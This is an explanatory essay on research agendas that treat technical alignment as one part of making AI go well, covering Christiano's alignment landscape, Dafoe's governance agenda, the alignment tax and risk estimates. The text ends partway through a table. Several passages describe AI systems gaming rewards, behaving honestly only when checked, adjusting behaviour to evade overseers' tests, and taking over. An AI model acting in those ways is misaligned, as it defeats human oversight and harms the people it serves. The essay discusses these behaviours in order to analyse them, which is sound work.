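# Research agendas and maps that treat technical alignment as one part of making AI go well

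## What does it mean to call alignment one part of making AI go well?

Alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that try to do what their operators want. Many researchers who expect AI to become far more capable than people consider it an urgent technical problem. Some of them add that solving it would still leave many problems unsolved. The operator may be a dictator, for example, or an army with a growing lead over a rival, which might attack before it is too late. Writers who take this view often make a map, which is a text or diagram that divides the task of making AI go well into parts, with alignment as only one of them.

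Three of these maps are especially well known. Paul Christiano drew his while at OpenAI, where he went to research alignment after a doctorate in learning theory (AXRP, 2021). He presented it in 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and posted the main slide that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Allan Dafoe wrote the research agenda *AI Governance* (2018) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who came to the subject from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published his list, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, on his blog Cold Takes. Dafoe uses "transformative AI" for AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, while Karnofsky reserves the term for AI that brings changes on the scale of the industrial revolution.

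The three did not work in isolation, so agreement between their maps counts for less than it would among strangers. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Karnofsky for his input, and by 2021 Christiano was both a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

### Alignment, safety and governance

Christiano calls an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what that operator wants it to do, a narrow sense of "alignment" often called intent alignment. He compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help, but who may still misunderstand an instruction or know too little about the world to see that an errand will have a bad side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they believe the boss likes them is aligned even if the boss prefers oranges. The assistant made the mistake through lack of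 knowledge, and Christiano counts knowledge and ability as part of competence, meaning how well a system achieves what it is trying to do.

Under this narrow definition, locking a hostile AI system inside a secure computer may be prudent, but it is not alignment, because it doesn't change the system's aims. The definition also excludes the question of what the operator ought to want. Christiano concedes that it is very imprecise. Nobody has a settled way to establish what an AI system is "trying" to do, and he thinks it would be a mistake to infer a system's aims directly from the objective its designers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet most people want other things too. Some researchers prefer a broader meaning of "alignment" that includes, for instance, helping people to understand their own values.

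Alignment is one branch of AI safety, a wider technical field. Keeping hackers out of a self-driving car and making sure its cameras detect a pedestrian in fog are both safety work, though neither changes the car's goals. Some authors also use "AI safety" to cover laws and policies. But Dafoe limits safety to the technical questions of how to build AI, and uses "AI governance" for the institutions and settings in which people build and use it. He says the purpose of governance is to ensure that those people have, among other things, the incentives, time, training and resources to act for the benefit of humanity.

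Ordinary business decisions can involve both technical alignment and governance. How to align a company's next model is a technical question, but whether the company spends an extra six months doing so while a competitor prepares to launch is a question of governance. *Alignment is not all you need* describes how developers might have a solution to alignment and fail to implement it properly, and how a responsible company that slows down risks losing its advantage to a less careful one. Governance therefore affects whether anyone builds aligned systems, as well as what happens once they exist.

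### Necessary and sufficient conditions

People who call alignment one part of making AI go well usually mean that it is necessary but not sufficient. In their view, AI cannot go well without alignment, but it could still go badly for other reasons even if alignment is achieved.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose that alignment succeeds with probability 0.9 and that, if it does, people handle everything else well with probability 0.6.

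| | Alignment succeeds | Everything else goes well, given alignment | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | |
| Alignment made certain | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Everything else made certain | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

In this example, perfecting the rest of the work would raise the chance of a good outcome six times as much as perfecting alignment, because little of the alignment problem remains to be solved. This is true even though no good outcome is possible without alignment. If *a* is the chance of alignment and *b* is the chance that the rest goes well given alignment, the chance of both is *ab*. Perfecting alignment adds (1 − *a*)*b* and perfecting the rest adds *a*(1 − *b*), so perfecting the less likely part always adds more. A pessimist who puts alignment at 0.3 and leaves the rest at 0.6 starts from 0.18, and would gain 0.42 from perfecting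 alignment but only 0.12 from perfecting the rest. Two people can therefore agree that both parts are necessary but disagree about which to work on, because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

*The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) makes a similar calculation. It approximates the expected value of the future as the product of "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen. *Introducing better futures* uses illustrative figures of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. With these figures, perfecting Flourishing would add 72% of the value of the best feasible future, 36 times the 2% added by perfecting Surviving. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as perfecting Surviving.

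Surviving is broader than alignment, since a catastrophe need not come from misaligned AI, and Flourishing is a matter of degree, whereas the table above has only success and failure. The structure is otherwise the same and calls for the same caution. After weighing how neglected and how tractable each kind of work is, MacAskill and Trammell argue only that work on Surviving and work on Flourishing deserve comparable priority. A 36-fold difference in stakes does not by itself make one kind of work 36 times as worthwhile, since moving a figure from 10% to 12.5% may be far harder than it looks.

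The arithmetic also leaves out how the two factors affect each other. Suppose a campaign to put a trustworthy company in the lead raises the chance that everything else goes well from 0.6 to 0.7, but the hurry lowers the chance of alignment from 0.9 to 0.75. The joint chance falls from 0.54 to 0.525. The table's figures also depend on alignment being strictly necessary. If there were a 0.2 chance of a good outcome even after alignment failed, perhaps because people noticed in time and switched the systems off, the overall chance would start at 0.56, and making alignment certain would add 0.04 instead of 0.06.

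Karnofsky comes close to the strict version when he remarks that the other issues on his list "seem irrelevant" if misaligned AI defeats humanity. Dafoe instead writes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with the extreme risks of AI, which include misaligned systems. The two positions are compatible only if good institutions would ensure that someone does the technical work and that companies use the results. Dafoe appears to believe roughly that, since he doubts that anything short of a technical miracle would be enough without good institutions.

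### Two predecessors

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set social and strategic questions beside technical ones before Dafoe or Christiano did, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far outperform humans. Several of its chapters deal with controlling such a machine and giving it acceptable values. Dafoe's agenda refers readers to four other chapters. These cover how fast machine intelligence might grow, whether the leading project would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and what would happen to wages and population in a world with many powerful systems. The last, "The strategic picture", discusses the order in which technologies should arrive, the dangers of a race and the case for collaboration.

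A year later, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) proposed a research programme covering a similarly broad range of concerns. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT; Daniel Dewey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute. They drafted the document with input from a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and it became the basis of an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures.

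"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" opens with the economic questions of which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what policies might help people who lose work. Law and ethics come next, with questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes and whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be enforced. Computer science follows, under four headings. Verification means proving that a system has the formal properties its designers wanted. Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't still behave badly. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Security means protection against manipulation by outsiders, and control means the ability to correct a system once it is running.

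Alignment in anything like Christiano's sense is a small item in this scheme. The word "aligning" appears, in quotation marks, in a passage about how hard it would be to specify human preferences for a powerful system, and that passage is one topic under validity. Russell and colleagues divide their priorities into short-term and long-term halves, and only the short-term half has headings for economics, law and ethics. The long-term half, which concerns systems that might surpass humans at most cognitive tasks, consists of verification, validity, security and control. They stress that their examples are far from exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence of what they thought unimportant. Still, anyone who used the document as a guide to very advanced AI would have found almost entirely technical work, whereas Dafoe and Karnofsky ask their social and political questions about exactly those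 systems.

### What the form of a map reveals about priority

Dafoe's map is a list of research questions, Karnofsky's is a list of issues that could decide the outcome, and Christiano's is a tree of goals. Readers often look to such maps for advice on what matters most, but a map's form limits how much of that advice it can contain.

A research agenda includes a question because its answer might be pivotal and nobody has it yet. The author can also show that some questions depend on others, as Dafoe does when he calls the study of AI's technical possibilities a foundation for the rest. This suggests which questions to study first, but not which matter most. Dafoe warns readers not to expect strong advice about what to prioritise. He says he withheld it deliberately because the research community as a whole has a vast range of work to do and individuals should specialise according to their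 strengths. For choosing among questions, he recommends considering importance, tractability and neglectedness, then offers the simpler rule of thumb of starting with whichever question grabs you. The length of a passage isn't a guide to its topic's importance either, since he admits that topics beyond his expertise may get less detail than they deserve.

Karnofsky's list has a stricter test for inclusion. It covers issues on which doing the right things ahead of time could make the future durably and dramatically different, and it leaves out developments that AI would merely bring forward. Listing an issue therefore implies that the stakes are high, whereas a research agenda can include problems with lower stakes. The list does not show how likely each problem is, how much anyone can do about it now, or how the issues affect one another. Karnofsky makes those judgements in a separate section,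 where he puts misaligned AI first and describes his reasoning as "far from absolute". He can rank an issue low among his own priorities and still think it important. In a guide to his AI writings on Cold Takes, he describes many of the issues in the same piece as very important and getting almost no attention.

A tree of goals repeatedly splits an overall aim into smaller ones. Its great advantage is that a reader can trace a narrow technical project upwards and see what it is for. But plain branching lines don't show whether an aim needs all of the branches below it, as a house needs both foundations and a roof, or just one, as a traveller can take either the train or the bus. The multiplication in the table applies only when all the branches are needed, and the reader has to work out from the subject whether they are.

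Emphasis and gaps in a tree are also easy to misread. Christiano says the highlighted boxes on his slide mark where he spends most of his time, so they don't rank the field. The slide includes a box for the extra work of making AI safe only under alignment. Rohin Shah, who summarised the slide for his Alignment Newsletter, expected that coping with AI's effects on society would take extra work too, and attributed the missing box to a lack of space.

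## How does Christiano's 2019 landscape divide the problem?

Christiano's tree starts from the goal of making AI go well and splits it into making AI aligned, making AI competent and coping with the impacts of AI. The alignment branch splits six more times before reaching the technique he was developing. Effective Altruism Global published his talk the following spring as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), and Shah went through it split by split in the Alignment Newsletter, noting which branches Christiano worked on. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the slide doesn't specify it.

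| Goal | Branches | Christiano's focus | What the goal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI go well | Make AI aligned; make AI competent; cope with impacts | Make AI aligned | All three |
| Make AI aligned | Pay the alignment tax; reduce the alignment tax | Reduce the tax | Enough of both combined |
| Reduce the tax | Advance alignable algorithms; make existing algorithms alignable | Make existing algorithms alignable | Either |
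| Make existing algorithms alignable | Learning; planning; deduction | Learning | Whichever kinds powerful AI uses |
| Align learning | Outer alignment; inner alignment | Outer alignment | Both |
| Outer alignment | Learn from a teacher; do better than the teacher | Do better than the teacher | Doing better, for superhuman systems |
| Do better than the teacher | Extrapolate; ambitious value learning; build a better teacher | Build a better teacher | Any one that works |

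### Trying and succeeding

The boundary between alignment and competence comes from the definition of intent alignment that Christiano published in April 2018. Under that definition, the assistant who wrongly buys apples counts as aligned. An aligned assistant would consider asking whether the boss prefers apples or oranges, weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it already is and how annoying the interruption would be. It might still interrupt at a bad moment or fail to ask when it should have, and Christiano counts these as errors of competence too. On his account, designers don't have to give the system a complete description of the operator's wishes in advance, because a system that is trying to help has a reason to learn them.

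In the talk, Christiano suggested that intent alignment may be the minimum anyone would want from an AI system: "at least it is trying". More skill makes a well-meaning system more useful but a hostile one more dangerous. He also argues that competence might improve as the technology advances, while alignment is likely to remain a problem even for more sophisticated systems.

Shah defended separating motivation from competence by comparing it with a more familiar division, between defining the behaviour designers want and optimising a system to produce it. Both parts of the familiar division carry serious danger, because the definition may have a gap in it or the system may pursue a good definition unreliably. Shah thought that his preferred division puts most of the danger under motivation, because a system that is trying to help could make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human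 extinction. He allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning system that builds an unaligned successor.

Shah (2019), in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, pointed out that Christiano attaches an alignment tax to alignment but no equivalent tax to competence. Shah broadly agreed, and expected competence to need less special effort. He hoped that a powerful system with the right motivation would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, so it would matter less whether its skills were reliable in every situation. A robot that can't tell whether a box of old papers is rubbish does little harm if it asks before burning them. But Shah thought developers might still need verification, transparency tools and adversarial training (deliberately searching for situations in which a system misbehaves) to make sure that the good motivation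 itself is robust.

Another reason is economic. Most AI research already aims to make systems more capable, so one more person worried about safety would add little to that work.

Shah's argument depends heavily on the word "hopefully", and it did not persuade the cryptographer Wei Dai. Dai agreed that separating motivation from competence could make a large problem easier to solve, but he objected to the suggestion that everything urgent falls under motivation. Helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems, take skill as well as good intentions. A well-meaning system might give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement could not keep up. It might also sincerely try to help with a moral question and produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also doubted the safeguard of checking first,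 since a system needs some idea of what people value before it can tell which actions have a high impact.

Shah conceded part of this. He wrote that defending against manipulation probably requires great competence, which an AI system may not have time to acquire, though he thought the problem was further away and so less urgent. Christiano conceded more. He had originally justified his narrow definition partly by saying that a broader one would include many much less urgent subproblems. In the exchange with Dai, he said he shouldn't have written that, because it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of some research. He added that it wasn't obvious to him that alignment should come before the problems Dai had raised. He still wanted to discuss them separately so that people could compare their importance, and on this view the top of the tree sorts problems by kind without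 ranking them.

### Paying and reducing the alignment tax

Christiano divides alignment work into finding ways to pay the alignment tax and finding ways to reduce it, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*. The tax, also called the "safety tax", is what a company gives up by insisting on aligned AI. It might have to spend more money, wait longer or accept worse performance.

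Suppose a company could launch an unaligned model today or spend another $20 million to align it, but will spend at most $5 million. It will launch the unaligned model. Campaigners could change the outcome by persuading the company to spend $20 million, and researchers could change it by finding a method that costs $5 million. Campaigners could also persuade the company to spend $12 million while researchers bring the cost down to that amount. Alignment succeeds in this example whenever the tax is no greater than what the company will pay, so progress on one branch can make up for a shortfall on the other.

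Paying the tax depends largely on persuasion and agreement. An important company or government may need convincing that alignment matters. One that is already convinced may still fear that a careless rival will overtake it, and an agreement can reduce that fear. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start assisting it.

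Reducing the tax is the technical half, and there are two ways to do it. One is to advance algorithms that people already know how to align. If an easily aligned method performs worse than the leading method, the difference is part of the tax, and improving the weaker method shrinks it. The improvement has to be differential, as the Forum's entry puts it, because the gap stays the same if both methods improve equally.

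Christiano works on the other approach, which is to take algorithms that already perform well and make them alignable. Ideally, he would find a recipe for a whole class of algorithms, such as deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Improvements to the original algorithm would then automatically improve the aligned version. Without such a recipe, alignment researchers might have to start again with each advance in the field.

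This preference fits a wider disagreement about what alignment research should deliver. *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview recorded in August 2019 by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, contrasts his views with those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older organisation that is more pessimistic about the problem. Christiano cares more about building aligned systems that can compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI is more willing to settle for a system with very narrow capabilities. A system that can't compete has a high alignment tax, and somebody would have to persuade the rest of the world to accept it or go without. Researchers who expect less from agreements between companies and governments therefore have more reason to insist on a low tax.

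### From learning algorithms to a better teacher

The next level sorts algorithms by how they work. Planning algorithms search possible actions for those that lead to a desired result, and deductive algorithms draw conclusions from premises. Christiano concentrates on the third kind, learning algorithms, which improve by adjusting to data or experience.

Shah noticed that this is the first point at which the tree depends on what kind of AI people build. He wasn't sure that the levels above it apply to every kind of system, though they appear to. He thought the decomposition might be less useful for the risks from a powerful deductive algorithm, depending on how the algorithm became powerful. He wanted more work that starts from a concrete model of an advanced system and reasons about that system's dangers.

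Christiano divides aligned learning into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding an objective that incentivizes aligned behavior. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system robustly pursues that objective. If a company rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users and the chatbot learns to flatter them, outer alignment has failed because the objective was wrong. If the company rewards honesty but the chatbot learns to be honest only when its answers seem likely to be checked, inner alignment has failed even though the objective was sound.

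Christiano described outer and inner alignment to AI Impacts as separate sources of trouble. People may have no test for whether an answer is right, so they can't select systems that give right answers. Or they may know what is right but be unable to tell a system that is doing the right thing from one that only appears to. A developer has to deal with both. Christiano put the odds that there is a non-trivial problem here at only about two to one, and warned that his numbers were "very made up". He was optimistic that verification, interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model) and adversarial training could help with inner alignment, while MIRI was pessimistic. He worked mainly on outer alignment.

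The last two splits concern the source of the objective. A system can learn from a human teacher by imitating them or by inferring their preferences. But a system meant to surpass people at a task needs a way to do better than its teacher, and Christiano lists three. The system could extrapolate beyond the examples it has seen. Researchers could attempt ambitious value learning, working out what people value well enough for a superhuman system to act on it. Or they could build a better teacher, which is the option Christiano chose.

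His proposal for doing so is iterated amplification. When a question is too hard for a person to answer alone, the person breaks it into parts and gives them to AI assistants. Together, the person and the assistants make a better teacher than the person alone, and can train a more capable assistant. The process then repeats with the new assistant. This depends on being able to divide hard questions into easier ones. The same issue of the Alignment Newsletter describes a modest test of that premise by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who trained a model to split questions that require several facts into simpler ones. This greatly improved results on HotPot QA, a standard set of such questions. Shah took this as evidence that even a very basic way of dividing questions helps, at least with the AI systems of the time.

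MIRI's researchers thought that Christiano's approaches to outer alignment merely hid the core difficulty, while he was not yet convinced that a deep core difficulty existed. The tree also shows that his project would matter less if, for instance, powerful AI turned out not to rely on learning or companies were willing to accept a high alignment tax. Christiano responded to the risk that he had chosen the wrong box by arguing that amplification probably shares subproblems with whatever turns out to be important later.

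### Two places for coordination and policy

AI governance appears in two places on the tree. As Shah observed, some work on strategy and policy improves people's ability to pay the alignment tax, and some improves their ability to handle the impacts of AI. An agreement between companies to delay launches until they have aligned their models belongs in the first group. The second includes a treaty on the military use of AI systems that reliably obey their commanders, as well as help for workers whom such systems replace.

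Technical success would affect the two kinds of policy differently. If researchers reduced the alignment tax to zero, nobody would need persuading to align their AI, and a large part of governance work would become unnecessary, but the commanders would still have their obedient weapons. Removing the tax might even increase the need for the second kind of policy, since it would give more people access to dependable AI, including those with bad intentions.

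General improvements in coordination can help with both paying technical taxes and handling impacts. Shah's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially declined to release in full in 2019 because it feared misuse. The resulting debate gave researchers an opportunity to develop ways of detecting machine-written text, which Shah counts towards paying technical taxes, and to coordinate on when not to release a model, which he counts towards handling impacts. These activities do not fit neatly into the two categories, and one could argue for the opposite assignment. A detection tool helps society cope with a model that already exists, and holding back a model is a sacrifice its developer agrees to make.

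### How much danger lies outside alignment?

The tree has no numbers on it, but in the August 2019 interview Christiano told AI Impacts that the failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He stressed that this estimate covered only the case in which developers try to build an AI system that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. He said it excluded most of what people normally worry about.

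Christiano's figure is as low as 10% because he counted several separate chances for things to turn out well, which he called saving throws. There may be no real problem. If there is one, people may solve it in advance on paper, cope with it as it arises, or decline to build systems that would destroy everything they value. Declining requires coordination, so the 10% reflects both halves of the alignment branch, paying the tax as well as reducing it. Christiano acknowledged that the chances are correlated, because a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate, but he thought strength in one area could compensate for weakness in another.

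His argument for working on alignment relies as much on how neglected and tractable the problem is as on its size, so it does not require alignment to be the largest danger. He guessed that a really good understanding of the problem might cut the 10% to 5%. So few people were working on it that one more could plausibly contribute a thousandth of that improvement, or 1/20,000 of the value of the future, which he considered "a good deal".

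In December 2021, Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That average includes the possibility that alignment succeeds. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as possible. But he also said that alignment accounts for a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential.

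Some of the other dangers come from speed. Christiano expected something like one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, after which changes that once took generations might take months. A nuclear war that would otherwise have happened centuries later could happen within a few years of the first powerful systems. He suggested that calling this an AI risk is partly a matter of how we classify risks, like calling nuclear weapons a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought many such problems were for a later civilisation, run largely by AI systems, to deal with.

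The danger that scared Christiano most comes sooner, before AI systems are competent enough to help much. People are still working out what they want and how to live together, a long process, and AI will change how they talk and think about it. If the process goes wrong, there may be no second attempt, because a society that has adopted bad values will be content with them. Dai had raised a similar worry in reply to the 2018 definition. Christiano left the problem outside alignment even though he thought it serious.

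In 2023 he published a fuller set of estimates, this time as probabilities. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, by which he meant an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, made up as follows:

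| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones that they build do | 7% |
| Most humans die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity damages its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

More than half of the total, 24 of 46 points, therefore lies outside takeover. Alignment may account for less than the remaining 22 points. Christiano remarked that only the 15% in the first row, about a third of the total, really related to his day job. Some of the second row might also fall outside alignment, because under his 2018 definition an aligned system could build an unaligned successor by mistake.

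These figures also imply a 78% chance of avoiding takeover and, if it is avoided, a 69% chance (54 out of 78) that nothing else ruins the future. Preventing takeover for certain would therefore raise the chance of escaping irreversible damage from 54% to 69%, assuming that worlds saved from takeover would face the same other dangers as the rest. Eliminating all the other dangers instead would raise it to 78%.

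The difference between those gains is too small to support a firm conclusion. Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. He didn't recommend deferring to the 15%, still less to the other figures. The 22% doesn't show that he had become more worried since 2021, because it is the chance of a takeover, while the earlier figures measure lost value. A takeover might leave some value intact, and he wrote in 2023 that the result might not even be an objectively terrible future.

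The estimates also describe the risk that remains after people have tried to prevent it. When readers pressed him, Christiano said he would put the first row at about 50% if no one made any effort to avoid takeover, though he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario. On that view, precautions remove 35 percentage points of risk. The 15% already assumes that many people will work on the problem, so it doesn't show that they could safely stop.

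Others who share Christiano's view of takeover may still see far less danger from other causes. One commenter on the 2023 estimates put takeover at 24% but the total chance of disaster at only 31%, arguing that the world is robust and would take active effort to derail. Christiano replied that he also considered the world reasonably robust against extinction, but was less confident about takeover and other lasting failures because no outside feedback would push humanity back on course.

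## Where does Dafoe's 2018 governance agenda put alignment?

Dafoe divides his agenda into nine numbered sections and gives one of them to AI safety, the technical field that includes alignment. He places it among the technical facts that governance researchers need, next to sections on what AI might become able to do and how soon. His introduction also lists unaligned AI as one of four sources of catastrophe that he thinks the right institutions could prevent. Dafoe's agenda treats alignment as one of the things that good institutions would bring about, while Christiano's tree includes agreements and policies as ways to help people accept the drawbacks of aligning AI.

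Dafoe completed a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, many of them effective altruists, so he concentrated on extreme risks. He warns that this focus doesn't necessarily mean such risks are likely or the most important. He says more about risks than opportunities, partly because people often have less time to prepare for risks and markets are less likely to deal with them.

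Dafoe imagines that, a year after he writes, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push lasting 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber-operations, persuasion or strategy. Nobody there knows which abilities will come first, how hard it will be to build the system safely, or which plans for releasing it would be good for the world. His "AI governance problem" is how to prepare for this situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

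In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe said he had followed AI since his undergraduate years but built his career studying war and peace between great powers. He used to reassure friends that there was still time, because machines played the board game Go worse than people. He had planned to turn to AI once he had tenure, but DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo changed his mind in 2016, and he contacted Bostrom. He thought work on the politics of AI was about two years behind work on safety, because the first people to worry had been AI researchers, who naturally saw the technical problem first.

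### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe sorts his questions into three clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance. He compares them to parts of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. Politics is like the relations among developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and may harm one another pursuing them. Ideal governance is like the master plan, with the infrastructure, laws and norms that people would choose if they could cooperate.

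In discussing the technical landscape, Dafoe first asks whether many powerful capabilities will arrive almost together or one at a time. If they all arrive in one sudden burst, there is little point in studying their likely order. He also asks whether new capabilities will favour attackers or defenders, since a world with several great powers is more stable when defence takes fewer resources than attack. Finally, he asks whether researchers can use past performance and trends in resources such as computing power to predict when AI will surpass people at a particular task.

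AI politics covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. Dafoe asks whether surveillance and robotics will make totalitarian governments more resilient, and whether countries could agree on a global tax system to pay for retraining and redistribution if companies move to wherever taxes are lowest. He also asks whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He finds this plausible, but points to an economic model in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart.

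Questions of ideal governance include which values different groups could agree on, and what would assure powerful governments and companies that a proposed arrangement is compatible with their interests. Dafoe also asks which commitments people could make now, while the stakes are low. For example, people may find it easier to promise to share a future fortune before anyone knows who will own it. He calls ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in his agenda and among researchers generally.

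Dafoe developed the division publicly over several months. In a January talk at Stanford, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) used nearly the same three clusters, but his abstract does not mention safety. In May he told Wiblin and Harris that the technical landscape included the question of how difficult safety is.

### Four sources of catastrophe

The first danger Dafoe describes is robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation and cheap sensors could help a government find and disrupt its opponents before they organise. Autonomous weapons would remove an old check on dictators, who have usually needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out their orders. Power would move from the public towards leaders, and democracies could slide into dictatorship too. Dafoe also sees a possible benefit in surveillance, which might help countries verify that others are keeping an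 agreement about AI.

AI could lead to great-power war in several ways. A country that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker may decide to fight while it still can. AI could also undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe described how satellites, underwater sensors and social network analysis might reveal most of a country's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Each side would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither wanted a war. Automated systems might also escalate a conflict faster than people could control it.

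Misalignment comes third on the list. People might build broadly superhuman systems whose aims don't fully match human values, which could cause extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thinks this is much more likely if laboratories or countries are racing, since researching and implementing safety measures probably takes time and resources.

Value erosion from competition could happen without anyone wanting it, even if humanity escaped the other three. Suppose one country wants people to make the final decisions in its companies, while its rivals let AI systems decide everything and grow faster. That country must either abandon its principle or lose wealth and power, and it will face the same choice again with the next principle. In the conversation with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe gave the historical example of Japan under the Tokugawa regime, which kept the outside world at a distance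 until Commodore Perry arrived on behalf of the United States. In 2025 he told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that technology may merely open a door, but military and economic competition "forces us through".

Competition can support what people value. When a reader of one of his later essays objected that buyers will pay extra for safe cars and baby products, Dafoe agreed that competition rewards safety when safety helps competitors win. He worries about the aspects of safety that don't help them win. The more a little extra effort improves the chance of winning, the more effort people will divert from everything else, and he argued that this can happen even when they bear the risk themselves.

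Three of the four catastrophes can therefore happen with AI systems that do exactly what their operators want. Dafoe groups all four as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. A company that releases a dangerous system takes most of the profit but bears only a small share of the risk, and the rest falls on others, including people in other countries and later generations. He looks to institutions for a solution because societies have usually relied on rules and agreements to stop people from imposing such harms on others.

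### What governance researchers should learn about safety

In a footnote to the agenda, Dafoe says that AI safety and AI governance can be treated as two categories that do not overlap and together cover all the work needed to build beneficial AI. On that usage, alignment research falls outside governance. Dafoe explains that the agenda's section on safety summarises the aspects of that field most relevant to governance.

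The briefing begins with two kinds of accident. Some happen because a system is "too dumb", as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users to make offensive statements. Others happen because a system is "too clever" and finds a solution its designers didn't intend. A program meant to race boats collected rewards by driving in circles, and another learned to win at tic-tac-toe by making its opponents run out of memory. Dafoe warns that testing may not reveal such problems in a very capable system, which might understand how its overseers check it and adjust its behavior accordingly.

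For readers trained in social science, Dafoe compares alignment to the regulation of companies. Governments try to write laws that lead profit-seeking firms to benefit society, but Volkswagen still cheated on emissions tests and Enron invented profits through creative accounting. This happened even though the firms employed people with common sense and the regulators were about as intelligent as the people they regulated. An advanced AI system might lack that common sense and be far more intelligent than its regulators.

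Dafoe then lists six properties that would make AI systems safer. He explicitly links only one, value specification, to alignment. The others include reliability under attack, openness to human correction, and designs that limit what a system can do. Alignment in Christiano's narrow sense is therefore a small part of one section out of nine.

Dafoe most wants governance researchers to find out what resources safety takes and what it depends on. He calls the relationship between the resources people put in and the safety they get out the "safety production function". The resources include money, computing power, talent, time for evaluation, and norms that encourage people to report risks. Their timing also matters, because if most safety work has to wait until an advanced system exists, a company can't finish it years before the race.

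Dafoe sets out several views about how hard the problem is, without choosing among them:

| View | Cost of safety, relative to the cost of development | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | Modest effort reliably prevents catastrophe |
| Medium, with good incentives | 10–100% | Companies want safe systems, as builders want bridges that stand |
| Medium, with improving incentives | 10–100% | Early accidents bring pressure from customers, courts or regulators |
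| Medium, muddling through | 10–100% | Incentives stay imperfect, but the risks become small enough |
| Medium, with strong pressure against safety | 10–100% | Profit, power and overconfidence leave people too little patience |
| Hard or near impossible | Over 100%, perhaps far over | The task is like a Moon landing without a test launch |

Dafoe adds "We don't know" as a final possibility. He also notes that incentives will improve in time only if recoverable accidents happen before any unrecoverable ones.

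A hypothetical case shows why the time safety takes matters to governance. Suppose a laboratory needs 20 months to develop a system, and its only rival, which ignores safety, is six months behind. On the easy view, safety adds at most two months, so the leader can still finish first. On the medium view, it adds between two and 20 months, which could erase the lead. On the hard view, the leader will certainly fall behind unless somebody persuades or forces the rival to wait.

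The value of winning also matters. If coming second is almost as good as coming first, the laboratory may accept a long delay. Dafoe concludes that safety will be manageable without radical new institutions if making systems safe reduces performance only slightly and small advantages bring small rewards. If it reduces performance a lot, or small advantages bring large rewards, governance will be much harder and may require extreme measures. He wants researchers to measure something close to Christiano's alignment tax, along with the pressure to skip safety measures.

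The technical details could also affect which institutions are workable. Dafoe asks whether engineers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If so, inspectors might be able to examine the objectives without learning the trade secrets behind the capabilities, and people without technical training could debate the machine's goals. The nature of the safety problem might also affect other arrangements, such as whistleblower protection, a role for AI scientists in decisions, and explicit negotiations over a system's goals.

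Page counts give a rough idea of how much attention he paid to each subject.

| Part of the agenda | Pages | Share of the 37 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape, apart from AI safety | 10 | 27% |
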